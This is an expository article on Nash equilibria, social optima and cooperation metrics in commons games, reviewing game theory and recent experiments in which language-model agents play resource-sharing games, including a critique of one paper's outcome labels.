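# Nash equilibria and cooperation among language-model agents in commons games

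## Commons games, Nash equilibria and cooperative outcomes

A commons game models a situation in which several parties draw on or contribute to a shared resource, so that each party's choice changes what the others get. The usual example is fishing fleets on one lake. Economists and political scientists have long studied such games, first with mathematics and later with paid volunteers. More recently, researchers have used language models as players to see whether a group of AI agents will look after a shared resource and whether it behaves as game theory predicts for self-interested players.

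In a typical experiment, a program sends each model a prompt containing the rules, the payoffs and usually the record of earlier rounds. The model replies with text that includes a move, such as a number of fish or coins. The program reads the moves, calculates the payoffs and, if the game continues, adds the results to the next prompt. Researchers call a model that plays this way an agent. The agent can draw only on the prompt and its training, and its winnings are only numbers in a text. The wording of the prompt is therefore part of the game. For example, announcing ten rounds creates a different game from leaving the end open, even if the payoffs in each round are identical. The players may all be copies of one model (self-play), or they may run on different models or follow different instructions (a mixed group). Some prompts also give the agent a persona, a role with motives, such as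 an industrialist or an activist.

### Hardin and Ostrom

A common-pool resource is one that many users share, where whatever one user takes leaves less for the others. The best-known account of what happens to such resources is the biologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons". Hardin imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain from it but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so he adds another, and so does everyone else, until the pasture is ruined. Hardin saw two remedies, government regulation and private property.

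The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career documenting commons that their users had managed successfully without either. *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years* (Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello, 2019) traces the disagreement to two features of Hardin's story. He treated a pasture open to anyone as equivalent to a commons governed by a definite group, and he ruled out the possibility that herdsmen would talk to each other and find ways to cooperate. Ostrom accepted that tragedies happen, and noted that laboratory subjects who decide independently and anonymously tend to overharvest. Much of the dispute is thus about which conditions hold, and anyone who designs an experiment has to choose some. An experiment in which four agents share one stock and no newcomers can enter already differs from Hardin's open pasture, because the group is fixed.

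### One round with four players

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The social optimum is the set of choices that gives the group the largest total payoff. A Nash equilibrium need not be socially optimal, and its total payoff can be much lower.

Gilles, Mallozzi and Messalli (2021), in *Emergent Collaboration in Social Purpose Games*, consider a resource of size 1 with *n* users. User *i* takes an amount x_i and earns x_i(1 − X), where X is the total that all users take. The factor 1 − X represents what remains for future use, so each unit a user takes lowers the value of every unit taken.

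If the other players together take S, a player who takes x earns x(1 − S − x), which is largest when x = (1 − S)/2, half of what the others leave. With four players, all do this at once only when each takes 1/5, because the other three then take 3/5 and half of the remaining 2/5 is 1/5. In this Nash equilibrium, total use is 0.8 and the group earns 0.16. For total use X, the group earns X(1 − X), which peaks at 0.25 when X = 0.5. If the players split that use equally, each takes 1/8 and earns 0.0625, compared with 0.04 in the equilibrium.

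All four players would prefer the optimum to the equilibrium, but each can earn more by taking more while the others hold back. If three players take 1/8 each, they leave 5/8. The fourth does best by taking half of that, 5/16, and earns 25/256, or about 0.098, instead of 0.0625. The other three then earn about 0.039 each, slightly less than at the equilibrium.

| Four players, one round | Each takes | Total taken | Each earns | Group earns |
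|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Social optimum | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| One player leaves the optimum | 0.3125 (others 0.125) | 0.6875 | 0.098 (others 0.039) | 0.215 |
| Everyone takes a quarter | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A tragedy of the commons is an outcome in which individual use leaves the whole group worse off than a feasible alternative. Both the equilibrium in the first row and the outcome in the last row, where the players use up the resource and earn nothing, fit this definition. The last row is not an equilibrium, because a player who cut back from a quarter of the resource to an eighth would earn about 0.016 instead of zero. Agents that exhaust the resource in this game therefore do worse than selfish players would, and their behaviour does not match the Nash prediction. The equilibrium approaches the ruin Hardin described only as the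 number of users grows. With *n* users, it leaves 1/(n + 1) of the resource untouched, which is a fifth for four users and one per cent for 99.

A dominated action is one that earns its player less than some alternative, whatever the others do. Taking more than half the resource is dominated here, since taking exactly half always earns more. Taking an eighth is not dominated, because it is the best reply when the other three players take three quarters between them. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) write in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* that taking more typically dominates restraint in common-pool problems. That is true of many games with a simple choice between harvesting and refraining, but not of this one. An agent that picks a dominated action has either misjudged the payoffs or is pursuing something besides its own payoff, whereas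 an agent that takes an eighth may expect the others to be greedy.

Concern for others also changes which outcomes are stable. Dayanıklı and Laurière (2025), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games*, observe that the tragedy of the commons occurs less often in practice than models of pure self-interest imply, and they define equilibria for agents who mix selfish and altruistic aims. In the four-player game, if each player counts a gain to another as worth half a gain to itself, the equilibrium take falls from 0.2 to about 0.154 and the group earns 0.237, roughly 95% of the maximum. A language model might have such leanings from its training or from a persona, and they would not appear in the payoffs printed in the prompt. When experimenters refer to the Nash equilibrium, they normally mean the equilibrium for the printed payoffs.

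The order of moves also affects the outcome. Gilles and colleagues let a coalition of users fix its joint take first, after which everyone else responds selfishly. With eight users, a coalition of five is stable because no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The coalition raises the combined payoff of all eight users only modestly, from 0.099 when nobody cooperates to about 0.109, compared with 0.25 at the optimum. Each outsider earns more than each member.

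### What repetition changes

If the same four players play repeatedly, with a fresh resource each round, and know which round is the last, the standard argument is backward induction. In the last round, there are no later rounds for their choices to affect, so each player takes 0.2. Play in the round before cannot change that, so each takes 0.2 there as well, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. This gives a single answer because the one-round game has only one equilibrium. If it had several, players could reward early restraint by settling on a better equilibrium at the end.

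Not everyone accepts the backward induction argument. LessWrong's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, an entry on a website about rationality and AI, applies it to a hundred rounds of the two-player game in which each side does better by defecting although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The entry also reports Douglas Hofstadter's objection that rational agents facing the same problem must reach the same conclusion, and should take this into account when choosing. The objection has some force in self-play, where the players are copies of the same model, although copies given different histories, or sampled with some randomness, may choose different moves. People do not reliably follow backward induction either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Howard Raiffa ran informal experiments around 1950 in which neither tutored nor untutored subjects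 played as the argument prescribes.

Threats can work when the game has no known last round. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability δ, and each player takes 0.125 as long as everyone else has, but takes 0.2 forever after any breach. A player who cheats gains about 0.035 once and then loses 0.0225 in every later round. If δ is at least 25/41, or about 0.61, cheating brings no net gain, so restraint at the social optimum is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The threat is credible because everyone taking 0.2 forever is also an equilibrium, so no player gains by failing to carry it out.

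The general version is the folk theorem. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved that, under a mild technical condition, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others could force on them. In the four-player game, that minimum is zero because three players can always use up the whole resource. The theorem therefore covers outcomes worse than the one-round equilibrium as well as the optimum, so it establishes that cooperation is possible but not that a group will reach it.

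Fudenberg and Maskin also showed that a known last round limits cooperation less than backward induction suggests. If the game is long and players are even slightly unsure of one another's payoffs, some equilibria come close to the same wide range of results. An agent that cooperates in round three of a long game with an announced end may therefore not be making a mistake, if it is unsure of the other players' payoffs.

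### Stocks that regrow

A fishery differs from a repeated game in which the resource is fully renewed each round, because the next stock of fish is bred from those left uncaught. Each user therefore has a private reason to hold back, even without threats. Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, modelled two parties fishing one population, where each takes account of the other and responds to the size of the stock rather than to past behaviour. Akao and Sorger (2012), in *On the sustainability of a common property resource*, note that the equilibrium stock in this model settles at a positive level, but a lower one than under joint management.

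In a simple example, next year's stock is the square root of what the two fleets leave, so an unfished stock settles at 1, and each fleet values its catch by its logarithm. If the fleets value next year's payoff at 0.9 of this year's, the stock settles at 0.29 when they act selfishly and 0.45 when they manage the fishery jointly. If they value it at only half, the figures are 0.14 and 0.25. Patient fleets acting selfishly therefore end up with a larger stock than impatient fleets that cooperate (0.29 versus 0.25), so the size of the stock alone does not reveal whether its users cooperated.

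Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, studied equilibria of the same memoryless kind in a wider class of games and found an example in which self-interested users take too little from the stock. Payoffs in these equilibria still always fall short of the best attainable, so a healthy stock may accompany a loss of welfare. Akao and Sorger cite another model in which rivals preserve a resource that cooperating owners would exhaust.

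A single game may also have many equilibria. Sorger (1998), in *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games*, proved that a standard model with a sufficiently productive resource has infinitely many. All of them lead to overexploitation, but some keep the stock close to its efficient level for an arbitrarily long time. With enough players, harvesting at full effort is also an equilibrium. If players can also respond to each other's past actions, they can use threats, as in a repeated game. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, worked out which equilibria such strategies support in the fish war, and when no player can be made better off in them without hurting another.

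In more complex games, it may be impossible to calculate the equilibria directly. Perolat and colleagues used trial and error to train agents, which were not language models, to gather apples that regrow faster when more apples are nearby. The agents first became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map and collected less than half of what they had gathered when moving at random. Their harvests recovered only after they learned to knock one another out of play for 25 steps at a time, which reduced the number of harvesters. The usual theory gives no prediction for games this complex, so the researchers estimated equilibria from simulated play.

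We can therefore classify an outcome as Nash or cooperative only after working out the equilibria of the game. In the one-round game with four players, an outcome cannot be both. In a repeated game with an open end and a δ above 0.61, a group that takes 0.5 in every round may be cooperating and playing a Nash equilibrium at the same time. Researchers also differ in how they assign these labels to runs.

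### Three families of game

Most of the experiments use one of three designs. In a public goods game, players choose how much of their money to put into a pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares equally among them. With four players and a doubled pot, each coin contributed returns half a coin to the giver and two coins to the group as a whole. Contributing is therefore a dominated action in a single round, even though everyone gains if all contribute. In a collective-risk dilemma, players lose their savings with some probability unless the group's contributions reach a target, and both reaching the target and everyone contributing nothing can be equilibria. In a renewable-stock game, players harvest a resource that regrows between rounds, and the equilibria depend on the regrowth rule, how long the game lasts, how much players value future payoffs and whether they can react to each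 other's earlier choices.

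## How an outcome is labelled Nash, cooperative or tragic

Some researchers label a run by comparing the players' moves with a named set of choices. Others count cooperative moves, measure the state of the resource, or compare play with a calculated equilibrium. Two of these methods can give the same run different labels.

### A renewable stock with four players

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, ask language models to write strategies as code and then let the code play in groups of 4 to 256. One of their games has a renewable stock. With four players, the stock starts at its capacity of 16 and the game lasts 20 rounds. In each round, a player takes either an eighth of the stock (restraint) or a quarter (intensive extraction). If the players leave L, the next round starts with L + 2L(1 − L/16). Growth is fastest when they leave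 8, half the capacity.

If all four restrain, they leave 8, which doubles to 16 by the next round. Each earns 2 per round and 40 over the game. The group can do slightly better by restraining for 19 rounds and extracting intensively in the last, when there is no reason to save the stock. Each player then earns 42 and the group earns 168, the highest possible total. The lowest total, 16, occurs when everyone extracts intensively in round 1, which gives each player 4 and leaves nothing to regrow.

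If one player always extracts intensively while the other three always restrain, the four together leave three eighths of the stock, so a stock of S becomes 9S/8 − 9S²/512 in the next round. The stock falls from 16 to 13.5, then to 12.0, and approaches 64/9, or about 7.1, which is 44% of capacity. Over 20 rounds, the extractor earns 46.1 and each of the others 23.1. With two constant extractors, the players leave a quarter of the stock, and it shrinks by more than a quarter every round, reaching 0.04 at the start of round 20. Each extractor then earns 12.5 over the game and each restrainer 6.2.

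If the players know that round 20 is the last, the only equilibrium outcome is collapse in round 1. In round 20, extraction yields twice as much as restraint. In round 19, a player who restrains gives up an eighth (4/32) of the stock. That eighth can at most triple by round 20, when the player can take only a quarter of it, so restraint returns at most 3/32 of the stock. Everyone therefore extracts in round 19, which leaves nothing for round 20. The same comparison applies to every earlier round. In equilibrium, each player earns 4, a tenth of what constant restraint would yield.

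### Matching a named set of choices

In a one-round game with a payoff table, a researcher can list every Nash equilibrium and check whether the players' joint choice is one of them. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) does this for four agents in the roles of industrialist, government, activist and citizen. Each agent has two actions, so there are 16 joint choices. A run scores 1 if its joint choice is a Nash equilibrium and 0 otherwise. Nash attainment is the average score over runs.

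The researchers then classify each run that reaches an equilibrium. In a Green Transition, the industrialist produces cleanly, the government regulates, the activist campaigns and the citizen buys green products. In a Tragedy of the Commons, all four do the opposite. Any other equilibrium is labelled "Other". The researchers use the same two sets of choices to classify scenarios. A scenario is Green-dominant if the green choices form an equilibrium and the tragic ones do not, and Tragedy-dominant if the reverse is true.

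Nash attainment is all-or-nothing, so if each of four agents independently plays its part of an equilibrium 90% of the time, the group reaches that equilibrium in only about 66% of runs. A low score may therefore come from agents that usually play their part or from agents that ignore the payoffs.

The types are similarly limited because they describe only the runs that reached an equilibrium. If a model reaches one in 2 runs out of 100 and both are green, 100% of its equilibria are Green Transitions. If all four agents choose green actions in a Tragedy-dominant scenario, the run counts as a failure to reach equilibrium and has no type. Agents with personas almost never reached the equilibrium in those scenarios, so the types leave out almost all of their runs there.

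The formal definition of the Tragedy type doesn't compare group totals either. Although Manoranjan and Gaikwad describe the tragic choices as individually beneficial but collectively harmful, their test for an equilibrium measures only what each player could gain by switching. To show that an outcome is a tragedy in the usual sense, a researcher must also find a feasible outcome that is better for the whole group.

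In the stock game, the obvious profiles to name are the one where all four players always restrain and the one where all four always extract. The run with one extractor matches neither profile. The plan that earns the group its maximum of 168 also matches neither, because its players restrain for 19 rounds and extract in the last.

### Counting cooperation, survival and welfare

The cooperation rate, the share of all moves that are cooperative, is easy to calculate but does not reflect when the moves occur. The run with one constant extractor has a cooperation rate of 75%. So does a run in which all four players extract for the first five rounds and restrain for the remaining 15, although the stock is gone after round 1, so the later restraint preserves nothing. The group earns 16 in that run. If the players instead restrain for 15 rounds and then extract for five, the rate is still 75%,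 but the group earns 136.

Willis and colleagues also calculate a cooperation rate by testing each strategy against every possible history of opponents' moves, whether or not it would arise in play. Four players and seven rounds give 5,461 histories. Three quarters of them lead into the seventh and final round, so the average mostly reflects how a strategy behaves in that round.

Survival rate is the share of runs in which the stock is never exhausted, so it measures the state of the resource rather than the players' moves. The run with one extractor counts as a survival. Taken literally, the definition also includes the run with two, because the stock keeps shrinking but never reaches exactly zero. Researchers therefore need a cut-off, such as a small percentage of capacity, and their choice can change the result. A rule that checks the stock after the last harvest also records the group's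 best plan as a collapse, because that plan empties the stock in round 20, the final round.

Welfare efficiency measures what the group earned. If U is the group's total payoff, the formula is

(U − lowest possible U) / (highest possible U − lowest possible U).

In the stock game, totals range from 16 to 168. With constant restraint, the group earns 160 and scores 0.95. With one extractor, it earns 115 and scores a middling 0.65, and with two it scores 0.14. The score of 0.65 does not show that one player earned twice as much as each of the others.

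A score near 0 or 1 is also not enough to tell whether the players were at an equilibrium, because the ends of the scale mean different things in different games. In a public goods game with four players and a doubled pot, a score of 0 means that nobody contributed, which is the equilibrium of a single round. Willis and colleagues also use a version of the collective-risk dilemma in which everyone receives 2 if at least half the players contribute, and those who do not contribute keep 1. With four players, the total is highest when exactly two contribute, which scores 1 and is a Nash equilibrium. Nobody contributing is another equilibrium, but it scores 0.14. The score is lowest, at 0, when only one player contributes, because that player gives up 1 and the group still misses the threshold. Universal contribution scores only 0.71 because two of the four contributions are unnecessary.

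Perolat and colleagues argued that no single number can adequately describe a group whose members have partly conflicting interests, and proposed four measures for their apple-gathering agents:

- Efficiency is the group's total reward divided by the number of time steps. Unlike welfare efficiency, it has no fixed upper limit.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. With N players, it is 1 minus the sum of the payoff differences over all ordered pairs, divided by 2N times the total payoff.
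- Sustainability is the average time step at which agents receive a reward. Early depletion lowers it.
- Peace is the average number of agents still in play, as opposed to those serving a time-out after another agent has hit them with a beam.

Equality is 0.85 for the run with one extractor. It is 1 when all four players destroy the stock in round 1, because they are then equally poor. Sustainability does not transfer well to the stock game. It counts every step on which an agent earned something, however little, so it is 10.5 both under constant restraint and when two extractors run the stock down to almost nothing. If we weight each round by the amount harvested, the second figure falls to 3.4. The original game has no such long tail of tiny rewards because apples come in whole units. Peace is not a useful measure in a game without time-outs.

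### Distance from a calculated benchmark

A researcher can also calculate a reference level for the resource and measure how far the group falls short. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, do this for four agents that share an energy reserve. The reserve regrows fastest at half its capacity, so they use that level as the reference. Their reserve gap over T rounds is

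(1/T) × the sum over rounds of max(0, M − S) / M,

where S is the reserve at the end of a round and M is half the capacity at that time. A round that ends at or above M adds nothing, so a surplus in one round cannot cancel a deficit in another. A gap of 0 means that the reserve never ended a round below M, and a gap of 1 means that it was always empty.

Heavy use also reduces this reserve's capacity, which lowers M. The full capacity is 60, so M starts at 30. If wear cuts the capacity to 48, M falls to 24, and a reserve of 24 then has no gap, although it would have had one at the start. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore report the lost capacity alongside the gap.

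The same formula works for the stock game if S is the amount left after each harvest and M is 8. The run with one extractor then has a gap of 0.57.

| Play over 20 rounds | Each player earns | Left after last harvest | Cooperation rate | Welfare efficiency | Reserve gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All restrain, then all extract in round 20 | 42 | 0 | 95% | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| All restrain throughout | 40 | 8 | 100% | 0.95 | 0 |
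| One constant extractor | 46.1 (others 23.1) | 2.8 | 75% | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Two constant extractors | 12.5 (others 6.2) | 0.01 | 50% | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| All extract throughout | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 1.00 |

If the players know when the game ends, only the last row is an equilibrium outcome. The reserve gap doesn't show this, because its reference level comes from the regrowth rule and not from the players' incentives. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore calculate two benchmarks: the best common policy for the group, which shows whether the agents could have preserved the reserve, and an approximate equilibrium in which each agent maximises its own payoff.

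Economists who study human players often compare each group with several calculated paths and choose the closest. In *Continuous versus Discrete Time in Dynamic Common Pool Resource Game Experiments*, Djiguemde, Dubois and colleagues (2022) had 95 pairs of students draw on a simulated groundwater stock that began at 15, and calculated three paths for it. On the optimal path, players maximise their joint payoff, and the stock ends at 20. On the feedback path, a Nash equilibrium, each player maximises their own payoff while taking account of how the stock will change, and the stock ends at 6.6. On the myopic path, players consider only the current payoff and reduce the stock almost to zero. A depleted stock could therefore come from players who plan ahead selfishly or who do not plan at all.

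To classify a pair, the economists averaged the squared differences between its extraction and the extraction each path prescribed. They calculated the prescribed extraction from the pair's actual stock at that moment. Otherwise, a pair that made mistakes for 30 seconds and then played optimally would have appeared to deviate from optimal play for the rest of the game.

However, one path will always be closest, even if the pair is following none of them. The economists point out that the same test would also find that a player's extraction resembles the temperature in either Moscow or Istanbul. They therefore required a pair's extraction to rise and fall with the path's prescriptions to a statistically significant degree. Only 32 pairs, or 34%, passed: 17 were myopic, 12 followed the feedback equilibrium and 3 were optimal. Adding looser categories, such as keeping the stock near its starting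 level, raised the share of pairs with a label to 85%, but those categories did not correspond to any theoretical prediction.

In a separate treatment, 200 students each managed a stock alone, and only 37% were classified as optimal. Some departures from the optimal path in the two-player game may therefore reflect the difficulty of managing a changing stock rather than a refusal to cooperate. Having a language model play alone could provide the same kind of comparison.

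Vespa (2020), in *An Experimental Investigation of Cooperation in the Dynamic Common Pool Game*, compared human play with equilibrium strategies that respond only to the current state of the game. The most common behaviour was consistent with these strategies even when the incentives to cooperate were large, although the strategies became less popular as those incentives grew. The efficient, cooperative outcome was also a Nash equilibrium, because strategies that respond to past behaviour could have supported it, but the subjects mostly failed to reach it.

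### Testing for best responses

The most direct test for a Nash equilibrium is to calculate how much each player could have gained by changing only its own strategy. If each player has two actions and the payoffs are in a table, this takes one comparison per player. It is harder in a repeated game, because the record of moves does not show how the others would have reacted to a different move. When the strategies are computer code, as in the experiments by Willis and colleagues, a researcher can change one strategy and play the game again.

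The answer also depends on which alternatives the researcher allows. Suppose players in the stock game must choose one action and repeat it for all 20 rounds.

| Other players who always extract | Earnings from always restraining | Earnings from always extracting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 46.1 |
| 1 | 23.1 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 6.24 | 6.17 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4 |

Under this restriction, one extractor and three restrainers form a Nash equilibrium. The extractor would earn less by restraining (40 instead of 46.1), and a restrainer would earn less by extracting (12.5 instead of 23.1). Four extractors also form an equilibrium. If players may change their action during the game, the outcome with one extractor is no longer an equilibrium, because a restrainer could gain about 0.9 by extracting in round 20 alone.

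Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues face the same issue, because their calculated agents choose what fractions to contribute, save and request, and keep them throughout. They accept a result as an equilibrium when their search finds no policy change that raises an agent's payoff by more than about 5%. That is a reasonable approximation, but agents that could vary their requests over time might find larger gains.

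Perolat and colleagues plotted a similar comparison, known as a Schelling diagram, for their trained agents. It shows the average earnings from each of two policies against the number of players who choose one of them. Late in training, agents that used the time-out beam earned more than agents that did not, regardless of how many others used it. Not using the beam was therefore a dominated choice, and the equilibrium was for everyone to use it. However, the average harvest was highest when seven agents did not use the beam.

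In the stock game with constant actions, neither choice is dominated, since the better one depends on what the others do. In round 20, restraint is dominated whenever any stock remains, so an agent that restrains in all 20 rounds along with the others gives up 2 at the end, whatever it believes about them. Restraint in round 1 is not dominated, because the others might restrain only while everyone else does. Tests for dominated actions require no guess about an agent's beliefs, but they can evaluate only some of its moves.

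### Common mislabellings

Depletion is not always a Nash outcome. When two players in the stock game always extract and two always restrain, the stock collapses, yet either extractor could raise its earnings from 12.5 to 23.1 by restraining throughout. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues observed depletion that did not match the calculated equilibrium, which preserves the energy reserve even under scarcity when agents value each round at 0.95 of the one before. A healthy stock may also be the Nash outcome. In a model described in *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability*, self-interested players preserve a resource indefinitely if it regrows fast enough and deplete it otherwise.

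An outcome that is not an equilibrium is not necessarily cooperative. The collapse with two extractors is not an equilibrium, and it scores 0.14 on welfare. In the games with roles and payoff tables, a combination of three tragic choices and one green choice may also fall outside the equilibria, and perhaps it occurred because one agent misread the table. To call such an outcome cooperative, a researcher would need evidence that the group did better than it would have under one-round self-interest. Inferring motives requires further evidence, such as an estimate, based on an agent's choices, of how much weight it gives to other players' payoffs.

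Researchers may also treat the equilibrium of one round as the equilibrium of the whole repeated game. Suppose the stock game has no fixed end, and each round leads to another with probability δ. All players restrain until someone extracts, after which everyone extracts. The player who extracts first earns 4 instead of 2 in that round, then a quarter of the remaining 13.5, and then nothing. If δ is at least 0.68, this is no better than continuing to restrain, so permanent restraint is a Nash equilibrium. Players see only how many others restrained in the previous round, which is enough to carry out the threat. Collapse in round 1 is still an equilibrium as well.

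The evidence for the label therefore includes what the prompt tells agents about the length of the game. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, for example, hid the number of rounds from their agents, so the agents could not reason backwards from a known last round. The rule for how the game changes between rounds also matters, because it can substantially alter players' incentives, particularly when their strategies depend on past play (Vespa and Wilson, 2019, *Experimenting with the transition rule in dynamic games*).

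## Single-round experiments with roles and payoff tables

Manoranjan and Gaikwad use one-round games with payoff tables to test whether agents follow the payoffs or the roles that the prompt gives them. Each of the four agents (industrialist, government, activist and citizen) chooses between a green action and a tragic one.

The researchers built 53 scenarios. For each, they chose an equilibrium, set payoffs for the 16 joint choices to produce it, and added a matching story. In 41 scenarios, the all-green profile is an equilibrium and the all-tragic one is not. In the other 12, the reverse is true. One green story includes a carbon tax of $200 per ton, and in one tragic story, a trade embargo cuts off parts for clean factories.

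The experiment varies whether agents receive a persona and whether they see a payoff table or only the story, which gives four conditions. Four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) play under each condition. All agents in a group use the same model, and none sees the others' choices. Each model plays every scenario five times per condition, for a total of 205 green and 60 tragic runs.

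### The debt crisis scenario

The paper's appendix lists the industrialist's payoffs in a tragic scenario about a debt crisis. These are four of the eight situations the industrialist may face:

| What the other three do | Industrialist pollutes | Industrialist produces cleanly |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation, no campaign, cheap products | 15.0 | −0.5 |
| Regulation, no campaign, cheap products | 12.0 | 0.5 |
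| No regulation, campaign, green products | 12.5 | 1.5 |
| Regulation, campaign, green products | 9.5 | 3.0 |

In all eight cases, the industrialist earns at least 9.5 by polluting and at most 3 by producing cleanly, so clean production is a dominated action. An outcome in which the industrialist produces cleanly is therefore never an equilibrium, whatever the other roles do. The industrialist earns 12 more in the all-tragic outcome than in the all-green one, so the group as a whole is worse off in the all-tragic outcome only if the other three roles together lose more than 12.

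The persona gives the industrialist a reason to act differently. It describes the head of a manufacturing conglomerate who prefers profit but could face harsh regulation after repeated scandals. In one tragic scenario with hidden payoffs, Qwen-7B chose clean production and cited its role and corporate responsibility. In another run with the same persona, it could see that polluting paid 15 or 14, and it polluted. But Qwen-7B groups with personas and visible payoffs never reached an equilibrium in a tragic scenario, so at least one of the other three agents in the second run must have departed from it.

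### How often groups reached an equilibrium

| Nash attainment (%) | Persona, payoffs hidden | Persona, payoffs shown | No persona, payoffs hidden | No persona, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Green scenarios** | | | | |
| Qwen-7B | 95.6 | 97.6 | 95.6 | 52.7 |
| Qwen-32B | 89.3 | 74.6 | 96.1 | 16.6 |
| Llama-8B | 100 | 99.5 | 97.6 | 93.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 90.2 | 98.0 | 50.2 |
| **Tragic scenarios** | | | | |
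| Qwen-7B | 6.7 | 0 | 6.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen-32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.0 |
| Llama-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the tragic scenarios, only the Qwen models reached equilibria, and they rarely did so unless the prompt showed the payoffs and left out the persona. The low scores when payoffs were hidden are weak evidence that agents ignore incentives, because the stories may not reveal everyone's incentives. In the embargo story, for example, agents learn why clean production is impossible but not what an activist would gain by staying quiet.

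The condition that helped the Qwen models in tragic scenarios hurt them in green ones. Manoranjan and Gaikwad attribute this to agents without personas responding more strongly to explicit payoffs. This explanation doesn't fit well, because the all-green profile is itself an equilibrium in green scenarios and any other equilibrium would also have counted. Agents that followed the payoffs should have done well in both types, unless some scenarios had several equilibria and the agents aimed at different ones. Perhaps Qwen-32B tended to choose selfish-looking actions whenever the prompt resembled a game theory exercise, which would raise its score in tragic scenarios and lower it in green ones. It can't have done so every time, though, because if the four agents acted independently and were equally reliable, a group score of 16.6% would mean that each chose its equilibrium action about 64% of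 the time.

The agents' written explanations do not settle the matter. Llama and Mistral used many game-theoretic terms when they could see the payoffs, yet they never reached an equilibrium in a tragic scenario. In one green scenario, Llama chose clean production because its average payoff was higher (10.1 versus −1.8). Averaging gives equal weight to every combination of the others' moves, so it is not a best-response calculation. It would also have favoured polluting in the debt crisis, by about 12.3 to 1.1, so it does not explain Llama's failures there.

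According to the appendix, none of the 240 tragic runs with personas and visible payoffs ended in an equilibrium or in a green outcome, so those groups must have mixed green and tragic choices. The personas had a clearer effect when the payoffs were hidden. Depending on the model, 28% to 58% of tragic runs then ended green, compared with 15% to 27% without personas.

Removing the persona also changed the agents' instructions. The neutral prompt in the appendix addresses each agent as a numbered player in a strategic game and tells it to choose based on the payoff information. According to the appendix, the researchers also told these agents to use best-response reasoning. Qwen-32B's jump from 0% to 90% therefore measures the combined effect of dropping the persona and directing the agent to the payoffs. One of the seven persona wordings the researchers tested could help separate these effects,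 because it keeps the persona but tells agents to maximise their payoffs. For these tests, however, the researchers report only the number of distinct outcomes per scenario, which averaged 2.2 to 2.4.

### The claim about equilibrium selection

Manoranjan and Gaikwad also conclude that personas determine which equilibrium a group selects. Their design cannot show this, because no scenario has both the all-green and the all-tragic profile as equilibria. Agents that always played the equilibrium named for each scenario would produce 205 green equilibria and 60 tragic ones, a tragic share of 23%, because of the mix of scenarios. With personas, over 99% of the equilibria reached were green because agents almost never reached equilibrium in the tragic scenarios.

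The reported shares of tragic equilibria also do not match the run counts. Without personas and with visible payoffs, Qwen-32B reached 54 equilibria in tragic scenarios and 34 in green ones. If the scenario type determines the label, 61.4% (54 of 88) were tragic, but the paper reports 88.6%, which is 78 of 88. Another appendix table counts only ten green outcomes for this condition, so the researchers may have treated the other 78 equilibria as tragic. For Qwen-7B, the counts give 26.5% (39 of 147). The reported 39.6% is the share for both Qwen models combined (93 of 235).

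More seriously, the outcome labels conflict with other counts in the appendix. Three tables there show zero tragic outcomes in every condition, even for the 54 runs in which Qwen-32B reached an equilibrium in a tragic scenario. A fourth table, which labels equilibria by the type of scenario, includes those runs among the 93 tragic equilibria of the two Qwen models. The appendix also lists 133 green outcomes for Mistral with visible payoffs and no personas, but only 103 equilibria. None of the 133 came from tragic scenarios, and in green scenarios the all-green profile is always an equilibrium, so there should be no more green outcomes than equilibria. The labels must therefore contain errors or follow a looser rule than the paper's definition. The attainment counts agree across the tables and are more reliable.

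Even those counts come from only 12 tragic scenarios. Repeating each one five times adds little independent evidence, because the researchers set the models to answer fairly consistently. The models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026, and later ones may behave differently. For example, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) found that cooperation in repeated games fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across successive small OpenAI models but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's Flash models.

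### Framing when there are two equilibria

A test of equilibrium selection needs a game with at least two equilibria. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to imagine a vote by every living person. Anyone who chooses A survives, while anyone who chooses B survives only if at least half of all voters choose B. Both unanimous outcomes are Nash equilibria, because a player who switches to B when everyone else chooses A dies, and a player who switches to A when everyone else chooses B gains nothing.

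When the prompt stated that A was safe, the models chose B in 4.3% of trials. They chose B in 68.8% of trials when the prompt stated instead that everyone would survive if more than half chose B, which left them to infer that A was always safe. The increase varied widely between model families. Mistral's models went from 0% to 100%, and DeepSeek's from 25% to 35%. With the second wording, the models chose B in 25% of answers that included visible reasoning and 81% of those that did not.

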